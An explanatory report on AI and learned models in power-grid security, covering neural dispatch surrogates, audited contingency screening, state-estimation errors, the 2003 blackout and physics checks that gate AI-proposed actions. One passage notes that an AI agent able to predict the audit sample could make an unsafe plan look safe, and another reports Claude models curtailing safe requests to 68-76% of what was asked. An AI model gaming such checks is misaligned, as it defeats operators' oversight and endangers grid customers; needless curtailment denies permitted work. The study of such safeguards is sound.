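An agent can also test a remedy before anyone carries it out. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which repeatedly changes a simulated grid and reruns the power flow until no violations remain or it reaches a set number of attempts. In one example, a line outage left the voltage too high at two buses, and the agent corrected it by lowering generator settings. With an accurate model, a similar test at Landesbergen would have shown that the current would rise, although the dispatchers expected it to fall.

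The agent counts a line as overloaded only above 100% of the rating in its model. The first line to trip in Turkey was carrying about 1,816 A, or 77% of its conductor rating. If the model contained only the conductor rating, the agent would report no violation on a line that was about to trip.

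## Learned shortcuts for contingency screening and dispatch

Contingency analysis tests an existing dispatch plan. Finding the cheapest plan that would pass the test is a much larger calculation, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict that plan. These networks are fast, and their plans often cost close to the minimum, but many of the plans violate physical limits. The danger depends on what happens to a prediction before anyone acts on it.

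### The cheapest dispatch that survives a failure

An optimal power flow chooses the generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping the grid within its limits. The security-constrained version adds the limits that apply after each contingency. If u stands for the generator settings, x₀ for the grid's voltages and flows before any failure, and xₖ for those after contingency k, the problem is:

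> minimise the total generation cost Σ cᵢ(pᵢ)
>
> subject to g₀(x₀, u) = 0 and h₀(x₀, u) ≤ 0
>
> and gₖ(xₖ, u) = 0 and hₖ(xₖ, u) ≤ 0 for every contingency k

The g equations are the power balance at each bus. Each h is the amount by which a flow, voltage or generator output exceeds its limit, so a positive value is a violation. This form allows only preventive action, because the same settings u apply before and after every failure. A corrective form adds separate settings for each contingency, limited by how much the generators can change their output in the time available.

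Suppose power in the earlier triangle of 200 MW lines costs $20 per megawatt-hour at A and $50 at C. Without the contingency limits, A supplies all 240 MW for $4,800 an hour, but losing line A–C would overload the other two lines. The limits require 40 MW to come from C instead, which raises the cost to $6,000 an hour.

The solver needs a copy of the network equations for every contingency, which comes to about 255 million power balance equations for single failures on the 9,241-bus test grid. The AC equations are nonlinear, so a solver can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with the DC approximation, commercial solvers slow down rapidly once a problem has thousands of contingencies. *Rapid Concurrent GPU-CPU Solvers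 for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (2026) notes that full AC versions are still computationally demanding.

Solution times also vary with conditions. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ipopt, a widely used open-source solver, took 24 seconds on a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid at ordinary demand and 83 seconds when demand rose by less than 10%. Neither run included contingency limits.

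Better hardware is shortening these times. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) cites an AC optimal power flow with 78,484 buses that took about 16 seconds on a graphics processor and about 390 seconds on a conventional one. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a solver for problems with thousands of buses and hundreds of contingencies.

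Learned dispatch models are an alternative to approximations that also need correction. Most electricity markets still calculate dispatch with the DC approximation and adjust the result afterwards. Johnson and Shin estimated the smallest adjustment that would make a DC dispatch satisfy the AC equations. Across a public library of test grids, generators accounting for an average of 15.6% of total capacity had to be free to change their output, and the cost was 1.10% above the AC optimum. Solutions from an AC solver that stopped at a looser tolerance still needed adjustments to generators with 6.1% of capacity.

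### What a learned surrogate predicts

A learned surrogate replaces the solver's search with one pass through a neural network. Its developers solve many cases conventionally and train the network to reproduce the solver's settings from the demand at each bus. DeepOPF did this in 2019 for the security-constrained DC problem. CANOS followed in 2024 with AC solutions and is described in its title as robust to N-1 perturbations. "Robust" here means that its predictions remain accurate when an element is missing, which does not imply that the predicted dispatch would survive the next failure.

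Some neural networks predict only the generator settings, and a power flow calculation is then needed for everything else. Others predict the voltage at every bus, from which the flows can be calculated with simple algebra. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on grids of 57 to 793 buses. The networks that predict generator settings were 40 to 140 times faster than a conventional solver, and those that predict voltages were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster. All came within 4.2% of the optimal cost.

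A drawback of the faster design is that the demand implied by its predicted voltages may differ from the actual demand at each bus. In one version for the 793-bus grid, total real power matched to 98.7%, but the match at individual loads averaged only 84.9%. An error of that size could hide a local overload.

A neural network can also predict which limits will be active at the optimum, or give a solver a starting point, as *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) explains.

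GridSFM, which Microsoft has released openly, is meant to work across grids. Bhan and colleagues trained it on 54 networks of roughly 500 to 4,000 buses, and its cost error averaged 2.45% under new operating conditions on those same networks. It did much worse on a 10,000-bus grid outside its training set, where the solver Ipopt solved none of 100 cases when started from the model's predictions. After the model was trained further on 100 solved examples from that grid, Ipopt solved all 100 cases.

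### How a small average error breaks a hard limit

The cheapest dispatch is usually at some of the limits, so a small error can easily violate one. In the triangle, C must generate at least 40 MW. If a surrogate predicts 38 MW, the dispatch costs $5,940, 1% away from the correct figure, but losing A–C would then put 202 MW on lines rated at 200 MW.

A prediction of 42 MW would be just as far off, but safe. Mean squared error, the usual training measure, penalises both errors equally. *LUMINA* (2026), which introduces another grid model, notes more generally that this measure rewards closeness to the optimum without enforcing the limits.

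Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested how often this happens with GridSFM. They ran 500 scenarios on each of two synthetic grids, one with 2,000 buses covering Texas and one with 500 covering South Carolina. They tested the original model and three versions with further training on solved examples from each grid:

| Extra training examples | Median cost gap, Texas | Median of largest real-power mismatch, Texas | Texas cases with an overload | South Carolina cases with an overload |
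|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.87% | 164 MW | 99.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.36% | 56.5 MW | 17.9% | 100% |

The mismatch is power that the prediction leaves unaccounted for at a single bus. A real grid cannot have a mismatch, so other generators would have to make up the difference, and the flows would differ from the prediction. The predictions did stay within the limits on voltage and generator output.

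On the Texas grid, the version trained on 100 examples had the smallest cost gap. Training on 1,000 examples tripled the gap but reduced the share of cases with overloads. Kemabonta and colleagues attribute the uneven cost results partly to differences in how they selected each version, but choosing by cost gap alone would still have meant picking the version with more overloads.

GridSFM also estimates whether a case has any feasible solution, but this estimate was a poor predictor of which cases Ipopt would fail to solve. Ipopt failed on 12 of the 500 South Carolina cases. The original model flagged all 500 as infeasible, and the versions trained on 100 and 1,000 examples flagged none.

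Conventional software needs checking too. The pandapower solver, one of three conventional solvers in the test, reported success on most South Carolina cases, but 98.8% of its solutions exceeded a line rating by more than the test's 0.1% tolerance. A safety case should therefore rely on recalculated flows rather than on a solver's success message.

Learned models can perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, trained three models on a 14-bus grid with each load within 10% of its usual value. Under those conditions, at least 99.6% of each model's predictions met every limit, so a good record on ordinary days would not have revealed how much the models differed in extreme weather. In simulated extreme weather, DeepOPF and a network whose training included the physics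 equations both fell to 0%. The third model, FSNet, which also searches for a feasible answer each time it runs, stayed at 100% in extreme weather and never fell below 94.6% in the other scenarios.

### Repairing a prediction

Afrin and Ardakanian added a repair step that works with any of the three models. The software runs a power flow with the predicted settings and combines all the violations into one score, ψ, which is zero when every limit holds. It then works out how the score responds to each setting and changes the settings by

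> Δu = −ψ ∇ψ / ‖∇ψ‖²

after scaling them to comparable units. This is the shortest step that would bring the score to zero if the relationship were a straight line. It isn't, so the software runs another power flow and repeats the step, up to a total of 40 power flows.

With this repair, every prediction from all three models met the limits in all five scenarios. The average time was 64 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 for the conventional solver. However, the 14-bus test grid is tiny, and the method is not guaranteed to find a feasible dispatch within 40 attempts. It also ignores cost while searching.

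Bhan and colleagues repair predictions by projection, which means finding the closest point that satisfies all the equations and limits:

> minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to g(x) = 0 and h(x) ≤ 0

where x̂ is the prediction. On the 10,000-bus grid, this took Ipopt at most 45 iterations in 90% of cases, compared with 295 for a full solution from a standard start. The repaired dispatch cost 0.57% more than the optimum. On a 6,470-bus grid, the gap was 2.04%.

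Projection can go wrong when the feasible dispatches form several separate regions. If a prediction falls between two of them, the closest feasible point may be in the wrong one. Bhan and colleagues prove that the projection is unique and lands in the right region if the prediction is close enough to the optimum, which explains why good predictions are easy to repair. But operators cannot use the theorem to certify a particular dispatch on the day, because the required distance depends on properties of the grid's equations near the optimum, which they have not yet calculated.

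None of these tests of GridSFM, the three smaller models or Giraud and colleagues' networks required the dispatch to stay within limits after a further failure. In the triangle, a repair that enforced only the pre-failure limits would allow 240 MW from A and nothing from C. A repaired dispatch therefore still needs an N-1 check.

### A full check afterwards

The full check of a single recommendation is now fast. Hunkemöller and colleagues timed their AC solver on a 2,869-bus grid with 3,804 contingencies. Their fastest version took 0.155 milliseconds per contingency on one graphics processor, and a conventional solver took 0.126 milliseconds on 80 processor cores. At those speeds, checking every contingency takes about half a second, but doing so for 1,000 alternative plans would still take roughly ten minutes.

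If a dispatch fails the check, the software can try to repair it and test it against the whole list again, or discard the prediction and run a conventional optimisation. The model then affects how long the operator waits and how much the dispatch costs, but its predictions must still pass the check before they are used. This protection depends on the checker having correct data.

### Using the prediction as a starting point

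A surrogate can also give a solver its first guess, known as a warm start. The solver still has to satisfy every equation and limit in the problem, so a bad guess mostly just slows it down.

Studies disagree on how much time a good starting guess saves. Bhan and colleagues report that it cut iterations by a factor of 7.6 on the Texas grid and 3.3 on the 10,000-bus grid. Kemabonta and colleagues measured solving time and found much smaller gains. With guesses from the version of the model trained on 1,000 examples, Ipopt ran 1.55 times faster on the South Carolina grid and 1.12 times faster on the Texas grid, where the gain was not statistically significant. Starting from a simple DC solution gave similar speedups of 1.48 and 1.17 times, respectively. The original model's guesses made Ipopt almost four times slower on the South Carolina grid.

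Bhan and colleagues describe a new model and training method, and Kemabonta and colleagues may have tested an earlier release, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two groups also used different measures, and neither an iteration count nor Kemabonta and colleagues' speedups include prediction time. On the Texas grid, the warm start cut the median solving time from 6.63 to 5.66 seconds, but a prediction from the original model took 1.32 seconds. If the retrained version is equally slow, the shortcut took more time than it saved.

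The results were better for safety than for speed, because Ipopt reached the same cost whenever it solved a case from both starting points. One warm-started Texas run exceeded its two-minute limit, so an operator would need a time limit and a conventional run as backup.

### Proving a bound on the worst violation

Tests on sample cases can miss a rare combination of loads that causes a large violation. Neural-network verification is an attempt to prove an upper limit on the size of the violation for every input in a stated range. Giraud and colleagues used a range that covers all loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

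The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron calculates 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero, and both a and b lie between 0.6 and 1. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 1.4. If the software repeats this through every layer and the final range stays within the limit, no input in the starting range can produce an output that violates the limit.

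The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, it calculates a range of −0.4 to 0.4 for a − a, which is always zero. Giraud and colleagues use linear bounds, which keep some of these relationships, and divide the inputs into smaller regions when the bounds are too loose to be conclusive. They also penalise the calculated worst case during training, which makes the networks easier to verify.

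On the 793-bus grid, a network trained in the ordinary way predicted voltages that exceeded a limit by at most 0.01 per unit across 5,000 test cases, where 1 per unit is the nominal voltage. The proof guaranteed only that no violation would exceed 53 per unit. Adding the worst-case penalty to training lowered the proven bound to 0.35 per unit but raised the largest violation in the test cases to 0.05.

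That is a big improvement in the proof, but a voltage 0.35 per unit outside its limit would still be dangerous. Nobody knows whether such a violation can occur or whether the bound is loose. Some results were stronger. The proof ruled out line overloads on the 57-bus grid, and it ruled out voltage violations at the generators on the 118-bus grid for a neural network that predicts generator settings.

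These guarantees apply to one grid layout and one range of loads. They also apply to the state that the neural network predicts, so they lose much of their value if that state does not match the real demand. For now, verification is more useful for finding weak models than for replacing the power flow calculation.

Tekeler and colleagues apply interval bounds to the security-constrained DC problem itself, on grids of up to 8,316 buses with thousands of contingencies. They calculate an upper bound on the market surplus, which is the value of the electricity minus supply costs and penalties for violations. If the bound is negative, the case has no worthwhile solution, and the operator can reject it without running the full optimisation. A positive bound does not show that any particular dispatch is secure.

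### Reinforcement learning for switching and redispatch

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error in a simulated grid. It tries actions such as reconnecting busbars or changing generator output, and it receives a reward for relieving overloads or keeping costs down. Busbar switching is attractive because operators can relieve a line without paying a generator to change its output. But it can also increase the load on that line, as it did at Landesbergen in 2006.

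RL2Grid, published in 2025, is a benchmark for comparing such systems. Manoharan distinguishes such benchmarks, which score control performance, from tests of whether an action meets N-1. A controller could keep a simulated grid running for weeks while regularly leaving it one failure away from an overload, if those failures never happened in the simulation.

One safeguard, called shielding, restricts the controller to actions that engineers have already found safe. Those actions may be unsafe in conditions the engineers did not consider, and a new controller can take the grid into such conditions.

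Manoharan demonstrated the effect on a 300-bus grid using ordinary optimisation rather than a learned controller. The old policy shared demand among generators in fixed proportions, while the new one minimised cost without considering contingencies. For the same loads, switching to the new policy raised the share of contingencies that would cause an overload from 30% to 61%.

### Auditing the contingencies that software skips

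Manoharan designed Audited Selective Verification, the method that checks a screen against a random sample of full AC solutions, for shifts like this one.

A simpler approach is to set a fixed threshold from past data and skip every contingency that scores below it. Manoharan tried this with a 15% limit on overloads among the skipped contingencies. On the 118-bus and 1,354-bus grids, the actual rate reached 50% to 86% under heavier demand. Updating the threshold as results came in helped, but the rate on the 1,354-bus grid could not fall below about 50%. When that grid was under stress, 97% of the overload-causing contingencies had scores that predicted no overload, so no threshold could separate them from the safe ones.

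The audited method starts afresh at each operating point:

1. The software uses distribution factors to give every contingency a danger score.
2. It picks a random sample of contingencies, the audit, and runs a full AC power flow for each.
3. It tests possible skip thresholds, starting with the strictest. For each one, it uses the audited contingencies below the threshold to calculate an upper limit on the overload rate of the whole group below it. It stops at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the budget and keeps the one before.
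4. It solves every contingency above that threshold in full and skips the rest, except those it has already audited.

The upper limit in step 3 is a Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n audited contingencies cause an overload, the bound U is the overload rate at which a result of k or fewer would have a probability of only δ:

> Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] Uʲ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Manoharan uses a δ of 10%, for 90% confidence. If the audit finds no overloads, the formula reduces to U = 1 − δ^(1/n). Keeping U within a 15% budget then requires at least 15 audited contingencies, and a 5% budget requires at least 45. If the audit finds one overload, the minimum for the 15% budget rises from 15 to 25.

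Suppose a grid has 1,000 contingencies and the software audits 100. Of the 300 with the lowest scores, it has audited 30 and found no overloads, so the bound is 7.4% and the threshold passes. Of the lowest 500, it has audited 50 and found three overloads, so the bound is about 12.9% and the threshold still passes. Of the lowest 600, it has audited 60 and found seven, so the bound exceeds 15% and the threshold fails. The software therefore uses the threshold at 500. It solves the 500 contingencies above it and skips the 450 below it that it hasn't audited, so it runs 550 full studies instead of 1,000.

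The software tests the thresholds in order and stops at the first failure, which keeps the overall risk of a wrong threshold at 10%. If it tried them all and chose the most generous one that passed, a wrong threshold would have more chances to pass by chance. Manoharan also lets the software choose among eight audit sizes, which requires a stricter confidence level for each and raises the minimum audit from 15 to 27.

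The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, because the audit then finds overloads at every threshold and the software solves every contingency. But the sample has to be random. An AI agent that could choose or predict which contingencies the software audits could make an unsafe plan look safe, so the random draw should be outside its control.

At a single operating point with the 15% budget, the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full studies, and the actual overload rate among skipped contingencies was about 1% or less. Stricter budgets reduced the savings:

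| Allowed overload rate | Solved in full, 118-bus grid | Solved in full, 300-bus grid | Solved in full, 1,354-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 24% | 47% |
| 15% | 71% | 25% | 47% |
| 10% | 75% | 26% | 47% |
| 5% | 100% | 37% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Manoharan's figures for the largest grid are inconsistent, because another comparison at the 15% budget gives the share solved as 23%. When the cost-minimising policy replaced the old one on the 300-bus grid, the method solved 84% of the contingencies, so its saving shrank to 16%, but it stayed within its budget. It kept the overload rate at 4.3%, while a fixed threshold from the old policy's data gave a rate of 16.6%.

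### What the audit does not promise

The guarantee caps the rate of overload-causing contingencies at 15%, which is high for a control room. In the example with 1,000 contingencies, it allows up to 75 in the group of 500. The method had already solved 50 of that group, so the permitted rate among the 450 it skipped is 16.7%. Manoharan's actual rates were far lower, but the proof does not guarantee them.

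A rate also doesn't measure severity. One skipped contingency might overload a line by 1% and another might start a cascade, but the audit counts them equally. Good average coverage is also different from finding the worst case. In the test by Mylonas and colleagues, the script that combined three rankings found the worst pair of failures every time, even though it missed most of the worst 20. Manoharan suggests always solving a short list of high-impact contingencies, whatever their scores.

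The 90% confidence applies separately to each operating point. If a control room ran the method every five minutes, the overload rate could exceed the budget in about 29 of the day's 288 runs and the guarantee would still hold. A guarantee for the whole day needs a stricter confidence level, which would raise the minimum audit for the 15% budget from 15 contingencies to 50, before any allowance for choosing among audit sizes.

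The guarantee also covers only thermal overloads. Manoharan tracks voltage problems separately and leaves out failures that split the grid. Policy may require a full check anyway, and the full check is now so fast that an operator with suitable hardware has little reason to skip contingencies for the one plan it intends to carry out.

### Errors that cost time and errors that cost security

The same neural network can be fairly harmless in one design and dangerous in another:

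| Design | Likely result of a bad prediction |
|---|---|
| Starting point for a security-constrained solver | The solver takes longer |
| Proposed dispatch, then a full AC N-1 check | The check rejects the plan, and the operator needs another |
| Score for audited screening | The software runs more full studies, but may still miss some overloads |
| Score with a fixed threshold | The software skips dangerous contingencies without warning |
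| Dispatch sent straight to generators | Lines may overload immediately or after the next failure |

In the first two designs, a safety case can treat the model as untrusted and concentrate on the solver, its data and the contingency list. In the last two, it needs evidence that the model is accurate in every condition the grid might reach, including those the model helps create. The results on South Carolina and in simulated extreme weather suggest that this evidence would be hard to get. Audited screening is in between, since it turns most model errors into extra work but is designed to tolerate some missed overloads.

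Delays can threaten grid security if the software handles them badly. If the solver misses a five-minute deadline for real-time dispatch and the software sends out the unchecked prediction, the check is lost when the problem is hardest to solve. A safer rule would be to keep the last verified dispatch, test it against current conditions, and alert the operator. That dispatch may be more expensive and may need manual changes as demand moves, but it does not expose the grid to errors in the unchecked prediction.

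## When the checker has the wrong picture of the grid

A power flow can catch a dangerous plan only if it starts from the grid's actual state. In real time, the state estimator provides that starting point, using the network model. An error in either can let an unsafe plan pass. If an AI tool drew up the plan from the same data, the same error may also have made the plan unsafe.

### How a state estimator works

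Substation equipment reports voltages, power flows and breaker positions every few seconds. A program called a topology processor uses the breaker positions to work out which lines are in service. The state estimator then searches for the voltages and angles that fit the readings best. The standard method is weighted least squares, which Cooper, Bretas and Meyn (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation*, describe as minimising

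> J(x) = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

where x is the set of voltages and angles, zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if x is correct, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ gives accurate meters more weight. Under a convention in *Spectral Initialization and Certification for Power System Angle Estimation* (2026), a missing reading gets a weight of zero, which removes it from the sum.

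A grid with n buses has 2n − 1 unknowns: a voltage at every bus and an angle at every bus except the reference. Operators usually have more readings than unknowns, and this redundancy lets them find faulty meters.

In the earlier triangle, line A–C carries 160 MW and each of the two lines through B carries 80 MW. Each line has a meter with a typical error of 5 MW, and the meter on A–C wrongly reads 190 MW. In the DC approximation, the flow on A–C must equal the sum of the other two, because the lines are identical. The readings miss this by 30 MW. The best fit spreads the difference evenly, with 180 MW on A–C and 90 MW on each of the others, so each reading differs from its fitted value by 10 MW, a difference called the residual.

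The chi-square test checks whether the residuals are too large overall. Here J is 3 × (10/5)², or 12. With three readings and two unknown angles, normal meter errors would push J above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the test reports bad data.

To find the faulty meter, the software divides each residual by its normal spread and looks for the largest result. All three come to about 3.5, so the test cannot identify the meter. Adding a fourth meter, which correctly shows 240 MW of demand at C, raises the figure for A–C to 4.9, while the others are at most 3.5. The software then drops the A–C reading, solves again and correctly puts 160 MW on the line. *JuliaGrid* (2025), which presents an open-source estimator, describes repeating these steps until no residual exceeds the threshold.

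### Errors that leave no trace

Now suppose the triangle has meters only on A–C and A–B. Two readings determine two unknowns exactly, so every residual is zero whatever the meters read. If the A–C meter reads 190 MW, the estimator accepts it and calculates 110 MW on B–C, although the true flow there is 80 MW.

Large grids have many more meters, but some places have little redundancy. When a reading strongly influences the solution, an error in it can pull the estimate towards the wrong value and leave only a small residual. Cooper and colleagues call these readings leverage points and warn that even one can compromise the detection of bad data. Several wrong readings can also be consistent with each other, and a wrong network layout can have the same effect by making many correct readings look wrong in a consistent way.

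Some layout errors don't change the readings. Suppose B and C each use 100 MW, and A supplies both. Lines A–B and A–C carry 100 MW each, and B–C carries nothing. The flows would be the same if B–C were out of service. If the network model wrongly shows it in service, contingency analysis predicts that losing A–C would put 200 MW on A–B, which is its rating, so the plan passes N-1. In reality, losing A–C would black out C. *Modelling Power Network* (2017) found that layouts the measurements could not distinguish were the main source of uncertainty in its estimation method.

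The estimator also cannot detect a wrong line rating, because ratings do not appear in its equations. Even if it calculates the flow correctly, the contingency analysis will compare that flow with the wrong limit.

Old data can be just as hard to spot. Hatch (2022), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a company whose estimator kept solving after a model update even though its power readings had stopped changing. Frozen readings can be consistent with each other because they were all once correct. The company added alarms for analogue readings that don't change for 15 minutes and digital readings that don't change for an hour. In *Real time Assessments* (2023), ReliabilityFirst asks operators how they tell a data fault from a model fault, and when they would stop relying on the estimator. An operator that uses an AI planner should settle both questions in advance, because the planner may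 produce an equally confident recommendation from frozen data.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was its reliability coordinator.

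At about 12:15 p.m., MISO's state estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230 kV line belonging to another utility was out of service, but MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status in the estimator. Staff corrected the status, and by 1:07 p.m. both the estimator and the contingency analysis had given good results. But while looking for the problem, an analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

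Staff noticed at about 2:40 p.m. and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which was in PJM's area, had touched a tree and tripped at 2:02 p.m. MISO had no automatic link to this line's status either. An engineer suspected that the line was the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line in service until about 3:29 p.m., when the operator called PJM to check. Contingency analysis worked again at 3:41 p.m., and both tools were running fully automatically again at 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade began.

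The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line mattered only because it kept MISO's estimator from solving. It had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area. A 597 MW generator at Eastlake tripped at 1:31 p.m., so an AI tool that used the last good contingency analysis, from 1:07 p.m., would have been planning for a grid with that generator still running. When there is no current estimate, the tool should stop recommending approvals rather than use the last one.

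Separately, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nothing was in place to warn staff that the alarms had failed. At 2:41 p.m. the server running the alarms failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

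Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., FirstEnergy lost three 345 kV lines because they touched overgrown trees. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. No power flow would have predicted these contacts, because the network model does not include tree heights.

Contingency analysis could still have warned FirstEnergy how weak its grid had become. After the first of these lines tripped, the grid no longer met N-1, and the Task Force found by simulation that some further failures would push lines above their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, and it ran none after losing the Eastlake generator or the first line.

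FirstEnergy received better information by telephone. American Electric Power called at 2:32 p.m. to report that a line between the two companies had tripped and reclosed. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report. MISO, PJM and a nuclear plant also called about possible line trips or overloads, but FirstEnergy's operators relied on outdated information on their own system and discounted the calls.

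By about 3:46 p.m., the only action that might have prevented the blackout was cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Nobody cut the demand, and at 4:06 p.m. the heavily overloaded Sammis–Star line tripped and the failures spread out of control.

### Two calculations from the same records

In many designs for AI in grid operations, a language model proposes an action and a physics calculation determines whether it is allowed. This protects against mistakes in the AI's reasoning, but much less against a wrong record that both use.

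Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a design of this kind on a 14-bus grid. Before releasing an action such as opening a line or changing a generator's output, the software runs a DC power flow and checks the result against the limits. Instead of a language model, Rafy used a program that proposed actions at random and was set to choose unsafe ones most of the time. In 500 trials, it proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the check released none of them.

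That perfect score says little about safety on a real grid. As Rafy points out, the same model, data and limits decided which actions counted as unsafe and which ones the check would release. The test therefore shows that the software applies its own rules correctly. Rafy then introduced errors into the data and measured what share of the unsafe actions the check approved:

| Size of error | Each load wrong by up to this much, in either direction | Every real line rating lower than recorded by this much |
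|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Wrong ratings did more damage than wrong loads because the ratings all erred in the same direction, while the load errors partly cancelled out. The ratings were artificial and the test grid was tiny, so the percentages are not estimates for a control room. But on a real grid, many ratings can be too high at once. FirstEnergy had calculated the summer emergency ratings of many lines by assuming that a wind of 1.9 metres per second would cool them. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was at most 0.6 metres per second.

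Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied wrong records in more detail on a simulated distribution feeder, a local line that delivers power to customers. The feeder had 123 buses and 26 solar installations whose output the operator had limited to keep the voltage down. Each of the 1,654 requests was to raise the limit for two to five installations. A request was unsafe if granting it would push the voltage anywhere on the feeder above 1.05 times its nominal value. The check could use only the operator's records and measurements, while Xia judged its decisions against a separate simulation of the true grid.

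An AC power flow with the usual tests for bad data approved only 3% of the unsafe requests when its data were correct. A feeder has three live wires, called phases, and many small installations connect to only one. When Xia recorded a solar installation under the wrong phase, the power flow calculated the voltage rise on the wrong wire and approved 42% of the unsafe requests.

Xia next added two checks that did not depend on the estimated voltage. The first reads customers' electricity meters at four points where the request should raise the voltage most, then adds the predicted rise to each reading. Suppose the estimated voltage at a house is 1.030 and the predicted rise is 0.015. The ordinary check gives 1.045 and approves the request. If the meter reads 1.040, the new check gives 1.055 and rejects it. The second check makes a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the actual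 rise at the meters with the prediction.

The two checks together lowered the share of unsafe approvals for several kinds of wrong record:

| What was wrong | Unsafe requests approved by power flow and bad-data tests | With meters and a trial step added |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
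| Voltage regulator's setting reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |
| Capacitor on but recorded as off | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong switch positions | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary bad-data tests caught the last two errors, but the check also rejected safe requests, 57% of them when the capacitor record was wrong and all of them when the switch positions were wrong. The operator would have to correct the records before approving anything on that part of the feeder.

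Wrong phase labels remained the hardest problem because the operator's record of which phase each customer meter is on comes from the same database. The predicted and measured voltages being compared might therefore be from different wires. With wrong labels, the meters alone reduced unsafe approvals only to 28%. Rereading the solar installations' own voltage sensors and using those readings in the same way reduced them to 29%. So for this error, nearly all the benefit of the meter check came from using a measured voltage instead of an estimated one. Having separate meters helped far more against deliberately falsified data, which Xia also tested.

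The added checks rejected 22% of safe requests even when all the records were correct. This is partly because Xia chose safe requests within 1% of the voltage limit, where a small meter error can change the decision. Farther from the limit, the meter check almost never rejects a safe request. A simple safety margin did worse. A 0.5% margin let through 13% of the unsafe requests with wrong phase labels, about the same as the meters and trial step, but rejected 51% of the safe requests. A 1% margin stopped all of those unsafe requests but also rejected every safe one.

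Xia also let three Claude models decide on requests, with tools to run the power flow and read meters. With wrong phase labels, a script that accepted the estimate without checking it caused a violation in 13 of 23 unsafe requests. The Claude models caused four, one and none, even though they were not required to check the meters. They were also more cautious in safe cases, carrying out only 68% to 76% of the requested increase in output.

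In a later experiment, two of these models could run the full set of checks as a tool. Making the tool mandatory did not reduce violations. With wrong phase labels, one model caused 9 violations in 50 unsafe requests when the tool was optional and 11 when it was mandatory, and the other caused 10 and 13. These differences are small enough to be chance. The tool had approved almost all the requests that led to violations, so stricter enforcement of its use could not have prevented them.

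These tests cover one simulated feeder. Transmission grids usually have more measurements for each unknown, so their estimators should catch more errors, and the percentages would be different for an outage planner. But the same problem can occur in transmission planning if the power flow and the AI both use the same wrong switch position. A safety case should trace each input to the check back to its original measurement or record, and list any inputs the AI also used as possible common-cause failures.

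### Separate sensors and records

A second set of sensors can help when a meter or its communication link fails. *Linear State Estimator Deployment* (Silva Saravia, 2022) describes an estimator that uses synchrophasors, which are voltage and angle readings that phasor measurement units take at precisely synchronised times. It runs 30 times a second, compared with about once a minute for the traditional estimator, and can keep informing the control room when the main system is down. It also always produces an answer, while the traditional method sometimes fails to do so on a heavily stressed grid. But that answer can still be wrong, and if both estimators use the same line impedances and switch positions, they will share any errors in those records.

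Two signals on a screen may also come from the same instrument. Hatch describes a substation where a voltage sensor was failing, so staff wired in the signal from a sensor on a nearby line. Relays there compare the voltages on both sides of an open breaker before closing it. The substitute signal falsely showed that the voltages matched, so the relays closed breakers onto a faulty part of the grid several times in quick succession. To show that two sensors are independent, an operator has to know how they are wired.

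Separate sensors cost money to install, connect and maintain, and using them can slow decisions. In Xia's test, the checks needed an average of 3.5 meter readings per request on clean data, and Xia notes that on-demand readings take minutes. More readings also create more chances for a meter error to block a safe request. The checks rejected 11% of safe requests with one meter and 37% with sixteen.

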